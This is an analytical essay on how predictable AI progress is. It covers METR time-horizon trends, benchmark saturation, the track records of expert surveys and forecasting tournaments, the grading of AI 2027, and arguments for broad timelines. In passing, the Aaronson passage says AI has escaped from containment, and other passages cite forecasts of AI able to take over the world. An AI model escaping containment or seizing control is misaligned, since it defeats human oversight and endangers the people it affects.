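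Forecasts of time horizons also depend on which growth rate is extrapolated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) discusses predictions made in January, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, while a four-month doubling time implied nearly 48. Cotra predicted 24, which looked too low within weeks.

Even the past trend depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR increased the number of tasks in its time-horizon measurements from 170 to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the new tasks made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

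Using the same 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 may have come from models passing through this easier range.

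The easy stretch can't explain all of the growth in time horizons, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling time of about 100 days. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about two months to nearly five.

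### When AI outgrows the tests

The intervals are so wide because the newest models succeed at most of the tasks. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems all score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and later models clustered in the high 80s, close to the human expert score of around 90%. A forecaster looking only at MMLU might have concluded that AI had reached a plateau. Models may also have seen the questions before. In one experiment, researchers hid an answer option, and GPT-4 correctly supplied it 57% of the time.

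METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Its suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

This makes it hard to tell one trend from another. Predictions based on four-month and seven-month doubling times differ by a factor of about 1.6 after six months. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 12, a gap the predictions would take almost three years to reach. Longer tasks would help, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, released an update in November that includes some. But timing people on a month-long task takes a month, during which the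 models can improve.

### From tests to ordinary work

The third inference is the weakest, partly because computers can grade benchmark tasks but not most jobs. METR itself found that the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs inside companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence that a horizon of several days does not mean AI can replace an employee for several days.

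It is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do so. If horizons in real work grew as fast as those on tests, a 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the horizon grew about 3.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every four months. Horizons are far shorter in real work than on tests, but it's unclear whether they grow more slowly.

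Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

AI models' weakness is most obvious where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

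A more direct approach is to measure how much a new model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain between models released four months apart, but it comes from one task with a clear numerical score. Kwa, a researcher at METR, also argues that even a huge increase in code may not speed up research by as much, because other work becomes the bottleneck.

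### Arguing from what AI cannot do

Sceptics about transformative AI often argue from present limits:

1. Current systems lack X.
2. Transformative AI needs X.
3. Therefore transformative AI is far off.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that X will take a long time to develop. Common candidates for X are continual learning, reliability and original mathematics, and the strength of the argument differs for each.

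*Continual learning* means improving through experience on the job. Most AI models in use don't do this. Their training ends before release, and afterwards they rely on notes and the text in front of them. METR's tasks conceal this weakness because the people METR timed were also newcomers. The first premise is broadly correct, but the second is doubtful, since a company might manage well enough with good notes and a newly trained model every few months. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists poor memory among the reasons AI might take longer than he expects. There is no well-established measure of continual learning to extrapolate, so accepting or rejecting the further premise is a guess.

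*Reliability* is a matter of degree and has been improving. METR finds that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. Whether transformative AI needs much more reliability depends on how easily someone can catch mistakes. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and checking were perfect, ten attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks that take people about two hours, so retrying would not have raised its success rate on such tasks much above two thirds.

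*Original mathematics* is no longer beyond AI. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In November 2026 AI made a proof possible. AI couldn't do mathematics at this level in 2025, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude then that it was decades away.

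That result also weakens a subtler objection. Some sceptics think current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the designs that would, because inventing them takes creative leaps. The claim that AI can't make such leaps at all is now hard to defend. But mathematicians can check a proof, often by computer, while it may take years to find out whether a research programme was a good idea. Progress in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence of progress in judgment.

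Judgment is probably a better candidate for X than any of the three. METR's tests suggest that current systems still lack it, and a company could hardly automate its research without it. Again, the argument doesn't show how long it will take, and two tests from one month aren't enough to establish a trend.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models which generate text piece by piece can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, so developers will need a different design. This is a better argument than a list of failures because it explains why continuing with the current design won't work. But even if he is right, the delay could be short. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

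Alexander, by contrast, thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work and is held back by confusion, a lack of initiative and a tendency to make things up. Since horizons are growing exponentially, he expects these faults to shrink at a similar pace. His argument has the same gap as the sceptics' argument, because he assumes that faults nobody measures well will shrink as fast as measurable abilities improve.

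### How far ahead a trend is informative

Predictions based on doubling times of four months and seven months differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, 6 after two and 14 after three. Trends are therefore a good guide to abilities that a computer can grade for about a year, and a rough one for two. Computing power, much of it already on order, is predictable for slightly longer, until about 2028. Trends in test scores are little help in predicting effects on the economy even next year, except that large changes usually take more than a year.

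After that, a forecast depends mostly on whether the causes of the trend will persist. AI progress can rise above the trend when researchers find a better way to train models, as they seem to have done with reasoning models in 2024, or when AI's help with research speeds up further progress. It can fall below the trend if investors lose confidence, if governments limit computing power, or if a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of advanced chips.

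Some of these events can be seen coming. For example, cancelled orders for chips and data centres would be visible a year or more before the growth of computing power slowed. Outsiders would have much less notice of a new training method, because its inventors have good reason to keep it secret until they release a model.

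## The record of AI forecasts

People have been predicting the future of AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. If AI is predictable, forecasters should have been roughly right, and too early about as often as too late. If it is predictable with a bias, most of their errors should be in the same direction and of similar size, so that later forecasters can correct for them. If it is unpredictable, knowing about past errors shouldn't help anyone make better forecasts.

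Suppose one forecaster dates every milestone three years too late, which is a bias. Another is four years too early half the time and four years too late the other half, which is *noise*, or scatter. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 3² + 0 = 9 for the first and 0 + 4² = 16 for the second. Subtracting three years from every date would remove the first forecaster's errors. Shifting every date by the same amount would not help the second, who could still be honest by giving a range of four years either way. *Overconfidence* means giving a narrower range than one's errors justify, and both forecasters would be overconfident if they gave a range of one year either way.

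### Simon, Minsky and 95 predictions

In a 1957 lecture Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem took about as long if the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s algebra problem that a computer program proved in 1996, counts as important. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

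Two predictions can't establish a correction factor for Simon's forecasts. Multiplying his waiting times by four, for example, would turn his twenty years into eighty and put the arrival of human-level AI in 2045. People also remember these two predictions because they failed so badly, and it is just as easy to find predictions that were far too pessimistic. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* quotes a 1903 *New York Times* article which suggested, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

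In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of public predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single date and compared how many years ahead different groups had predicted. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

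If experts say "about twenty years" in every decade, their predictions contain no information about when AI will arrive. But the study has serious weaknesses. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction, so the sample probably leans towards early dates. Reducing each prediction to one date also discards any uncertainty the forecaster expressed, which makes it impossible to check for overconfidence.

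The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Human-level AI had not arrived when Armstrong and Sotala did their study, so every prediction whose date had passed had to be wrong. People who had predicted 2040 might have been excellent forecasters, but no one could score them yet. And although "twenty years" was wrong in 1965, the same prediction made in 2012 could still turn out to be correct.

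Asking the same question repeatedly is more informative. If people know something about the date, the date they predict should stay fairly steady as it approaches, but if they are only repeating a habit, it will keep moving later and stay the same number of years away.

### What AI researchers expected

In an early survey of experts, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the table, the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the forecasts come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands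 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

From 2016 to 2022 the forecast date moved by only two years, as it should if researchers had some information about it. Then it moved 13 years in a single year, to 2047. (The table shows 12 because AI Impacts first published a figure for 2022 that was a year earlier than the one Grace and colleagues later used.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But some of the shift may come from asking different people, because the organisers recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely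 that enthusiasts skewed the results. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given a date close to 2047 a decade before.

The 13-year shift in the middle forecast is fairly small compared with the researchers' own uncertainty. Some respondents estimated the years by which the milestone would have three given chances of arriving, while others estimated its chance of arriving by three given years. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how much the result depends on how those two steps are done. In that reanalysis, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, full automation has a 20% chance of arriving by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a range of 55 years.

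As a group, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027, so they considered it unlikely but possible.

They did much worse on mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson leaves aside the dispute over credit, but writes that people and AI both made crucial contributions and that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to produce its 166-page solution. By October,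 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. To see how surprised the researchers should have been, suppose someone in December 2024 thought the chance of success was the same every year, with an even chance by mid-2054. That person would have put the probability of success within 21 months at 1 − 2^(−1.75/29.5), or about 4%.

Panels with more forecasting experience did little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that implies only about 6% for the first year. Todd, who had written that AGI might well arrive by 2030, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with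 known answers and having new insights.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but so many public figures make predictions about AI that one of them was likely to be right about almost any outcome.

### Tournaments with fixed dates

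Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, so participants have more reason to be careful than people answering a survey. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about human extinction. The 169 participants also answered short-term forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had been settled. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

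On AI, however, both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than participants had anticipated on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The forecasts could have missed in either direction, so the fact that all three were too low is good evidence of a bias. But the three misses aren't independent evidence, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

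Forecasters have also done well on questions of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey answers with the best scores at the end of 2025. The table also includes a result on software bugs from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
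| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% |

These forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average. They were too low by an average of 6.6 points, so forecasters slightly underestimated progress overall, though they overestimated it on software bugs. They also expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. If AI were as unpredictable a year ahead as some critics believe, the median forecasts should have done worse. FrontierMath is a good example, because the best score had been only 2% shortly before the survey and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Assuming that scores would stay the same would have given a bad forecast.

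The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, puts new questions to the same people every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, they include 60 superforecasters and more than 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Asking the same people avoids the problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where the median can change because the sample changed. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first round for the first time, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

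The value of a panel's forecasts depends on the quality of its questions, though. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch announcement, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. A reader pointed out that the experts hadn't been asked for that probability, and the institute corrected its summary.

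### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

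Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, yet his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the one Epoch AI's respondents had given for the end of 2025. Both groups were well informed and were forecasting the same benchmark in the same year, but Epoch AI's respondents were almost exactly right and the panel was far too low. That difference is noise in the forecasts, since both groups were predicting the same progress.

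Outside the benchmarks, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too optimistic, though his forecast for time horizons seemed to be on track.

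Todd attributes his early errors to two mistakes. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may go on to double from 10% to 20% on the steep part of the curve, but Todd intuitively expected it to go from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. People can correct a bias in this way, and the improvement would be hard to explain if AI were simply unpredictable. However, he was scoring himself over less than a year.

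Three of Todd's five formal forecasts came within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to tell whether he was overconfident or well calibrated. If he had meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and he was well calibrated, three or fewer of five independent forecasts would be right about 26% of the time.

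Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. This alone isn't very impressive, since someone who always predicts no change would also have been right. It is more impressive for people like Todd, who also expected rapid progress in AI. Many people assume that rapid progress must have large economic effects, so they would have got either the progress or the effects wrong.

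### How scoring can mislead

Todd concludes that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies underestimated recent progress. He thinks that what those leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. But forecasts can look biased because of when they are scored. Suppose forecasters expect 100 milestones in 2030, and half will come in 2028 and half in 2032. If the forecasts are scored in 2029, all 50 milestones reached so far will have come earlier than expected, and the forecasters will seem to have greatly underestimated progress, even though their errors balance out over the full set.

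The mathematics forecast is open to this objection. A forecast of 2054 will prove too late if AI reaches the milestone sooner, but we can't find out that it was too early until 2054. Armstrong and Sotala's sample had the opposite problem. Human-level AI hadn't arrived, so the only forecasts that could have failed were those that were too early. Some of the contrast between overoptimistic pioneers and overcautious modern researchers therefore comes from when the forecasts were scored.

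The persuasion tournament and Epoch AI's survey avoid the problem because their questions were about benchmark scores on fixed dates, so they are better evidence than a list of milestones that arrived early. Forecasters underestimated AI by a lot in the tournament and by a little in the survey.

Scorers can also leave out questions that are hard to settle. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined bias and accuracy separately for forecasts over periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and the other 42 could have changed the result.

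Organisers also tend to ask about tasks with a clear numerical score, which AI companies can train for most easily. A forecaster who underestimates progress on those tasks won't necessarily underestimate it on others.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most scenarios because it includes numbers and dates. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was on schedule and 50% means it was half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, then revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in.

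The pace varied widely across predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

The overall grade also depends on the method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters intended, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one they published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained these choices and published their spreadsheet, but other graders could reasonably have reached a different figure.

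If the forecasts in *AI 2027* had a simple bias, readers could correct for it by stretching the schedule. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they adjusted the 65% range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

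Their personal forecasts moved later and then earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo's date for AGI shifted from about 2027 to about 2030. In February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

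A forecaster who receives evidence for slower progress and then for faster progress should move both ways. A long series of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict that next year's evidence will make them expect AI sooner should expect it sooner already. On Metaculus, the community's date for "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. These two large revisions could still be a coincidence, or a fair response to two surprising years.

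The November revision is harder to explain as ordinary learning. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had graded the speed-up as behind schedule. Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

A single miss like this can be bad luck, and people are more likely to hear about surprises. But AI's contribution to AI research drives the whole model and was not an obscure prediction that a critic picked out afterwards, so a large error in it suggests that the model's range was too narrow. That would be overconfidence, even though the forecasters' scenario had been too optimistic and they were now, on this measure, too pessimistic.

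### Changing one's mind in public

Some people have explained why their forecasts failed, and these explanations can be more informative than the forecasts' accuracy scores. In a 2009 podcast, Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might take thousands of years. He called this being radically uncertain. He later decided, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change.

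Aaronson also partly defends his younger self. Hardly anyone had foreseen how much neural networks would improve as they got larger, and Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a different kind of discovery. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he could have used to predict what happened. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did predict something like it, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson doubted he had a sound method.

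If Aaronson is right that no available method would have worked, that is better evidence for Knightian uncertainty than the error itself. In a comment on Aaronson's essay, the AI researcher Peter Norvig says he distrusts Kurzweil's reasoning, which seems to be little more than extending exponential curves, but concedes that Kurzweil's predictions have been more accurate than his own. Knight thought people could learn how far to trust a forecaster from the forecaster's record, even without a theory of the subject. Kurzweil's record is hard to use this way because he is famous partly for having been right, and many other people who extended curves have been forgotten.

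By September 2026 Aaronson had moved much further. He writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems and escaping from containment would be a reason to panic. Both have now happened, and he thinks it would be dishonest to choose a new test. Keeping the old test is a good way to avoid excuses, but it works best when people write the test down beforehand, and Aaronson is reconstructing what he and his colleagues would have said. The old test may also have been a poor one, because nobody in 2006 knew that AI would be able to prove great theorems before it could do most office jobs.

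Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. That November, his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

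Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI is strongest. Mathematicians value new theories and questions, which AI still rarely produces. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, so it benefits more than mathematicians do from trying a huge number of ideas. This is plausible, but each test of a training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof with a proof checker, so progress in mathematics is likely to be faster.

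These changes of mind are weak evidence about when AI will arrive. People who become convinced that everything is about to change are more likely to write an essay about it than people who have held the same view for years. Many of them were also reacting to the same events. Mowshowitz collected revised forecasts after METR's report, including a prediction by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, that AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months, but he also included a section on sceptics. Christiano, Patel and Kokotajlo were mostly responding to METR's report and the mathematics results, so their forecasts are not three independent confirmations.

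### Which errors point to Knightian uncertainty

Forecast errors support the case for Knightian uncertainty when their direction and size change in ways nobody could have anticipated, because past corrections then don't show how to correct the next forecast. Stable errors don't make the future unpredictable in Knight's sense. Forecasters can subtract a stable bias, and if the noise is stable, they can use the size of their typical error to give an honest range, much as an insurer does. They can also correct for overconfidence by widening their ranges.

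Errors in forecasts about a year ahead look mostly correctable. Since 2022, forecasters have usually somewhat underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, and people who noticed this could raise their forecasts to compensate. The main exception is mathematics, where forecasts raised by the usual amount would still have been far too low.

Forecasts looking decades ahead seem to have gone from expecting too much to expecting too little, so no single correction would have worked for both periods. In 1990, someone who had learned from Simon and Minsky's failure might have concluded that AI predictions are always too early. That person would then have erred in the other direction, like Aaronson in 2009 or the researchers who said 2054.

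A less pessimistic explanation is that people building AI expect it too early and observers expect it too late. Simon and Minsky were builders and were too optimistic, and today's AI company leaders still are, a little, while outsiders and cautious academics are too pessimistic. If this pattern always held, forecasters could correct for each group separately. But the size of the correction has changed a lot even among builders. Simon's ten-year predictions took four times as long as he expected, while the recent predictions of company leaders took between one and three times as long. *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions have taken about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

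All of this evidence concerns milestones short of AGI. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so nobody can say how well calibrated such forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues add that a person can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions but poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. They see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh the forecasts of AI experts, who know the subject, against those of superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

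Suppose the first AI forecast to resolve is whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Kokotajlo gives this a 60% chance and Ege Erdil 20%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome three times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given the outcome twice the probability that Kokotajlo did. Neither result would be enough to show which of them is the better forecaster.

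They have also made predictions that will be easier to check. At the end of their November debate, Patel reports, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expected that by then AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

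## How wide a forecast of arrival dates should be

Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil gives 2040 as his median for full automation. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should have *broad* timelines rather than short or long ones, meaning a probability distribution that gives serious weight to both the next few years and dates many decades away.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

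In the first half of 2026, Ord forecast when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because it is roughly the deadline for anyone trying to make the arrival of AI go well. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years after the forecast. He gave a 10% chance to earlier dates and 10% to later dates or never.

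His main argument is that informed people have disagreed for years. Anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree see things more clearly. But if those people are equally good judges, one of them will see more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields, and no single person can assess all their evidence.

Ord adds that many of these experts have wide distributions themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a better summary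 than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions differ less than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's interval ran from about 1 to 25 years away, with a median of 4 years. Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 12. The ratio between the ends of the interval is only slightly larger for Ord, about 33 compared with 25. The main difference is that he expects everything to take three or four times as long.

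Ord gave the same median and much the same definition in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin on July 2, 2026. He said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it less likely. The interview took place four months before METR's report on Anthropic led many other forecasters to shorten their timelines.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Some of the newest forecasts give very short timelines. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. The longest current median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, who answered an unusually demanding question about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile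 professional in every desk occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First "general AI system" | Median November 2030, with the middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
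| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 16, 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
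| Kokotajlo | November 27, 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

Forecasts have moved earlier since Ord wrote, but it is hard to say that they have converged. Erdil's median was 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and is now 2040 for the full automation of all work, which should be harder. Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2030 to roughly 2028. The gap has shrunk from 15 years to about 12, but Erdil's median was about five times as far away as Kokotajlo's in early 2026 and roughly ten times as far away by November.

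In December 2024, the middle half of the distribution in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* ran from July 2027 to April 2043, almost 16 years. By mid-2026, that range had narrowed to less than nine years. But a crowd can grow more confident without good reason, and the expert panel's median is still two decades later than the crowd's, though some of that difference must come from differing definitions.

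### Three forecasters in one distribution

Ord thinks a *mixture* of several experts' views is a reasonable choice. The table gives equal weight to Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ord and averages their probabilities for each date. For arrival before 2029, it uses 60% for Kokotajlo, who put the chance at "higher than 50%", 20% for Erdil, which is his own figure, and 10% for Ord, which is implied by the near end of his interval. The figures for 2035 and 2050 are rough readings of their medians and ranges. The three forecasts are for different milestones, which the table treats as a single event.

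| Chance of arrival by the end of | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Ord | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 2035 | 85% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| 2050 | 95% | 65% | 65% | 75% |

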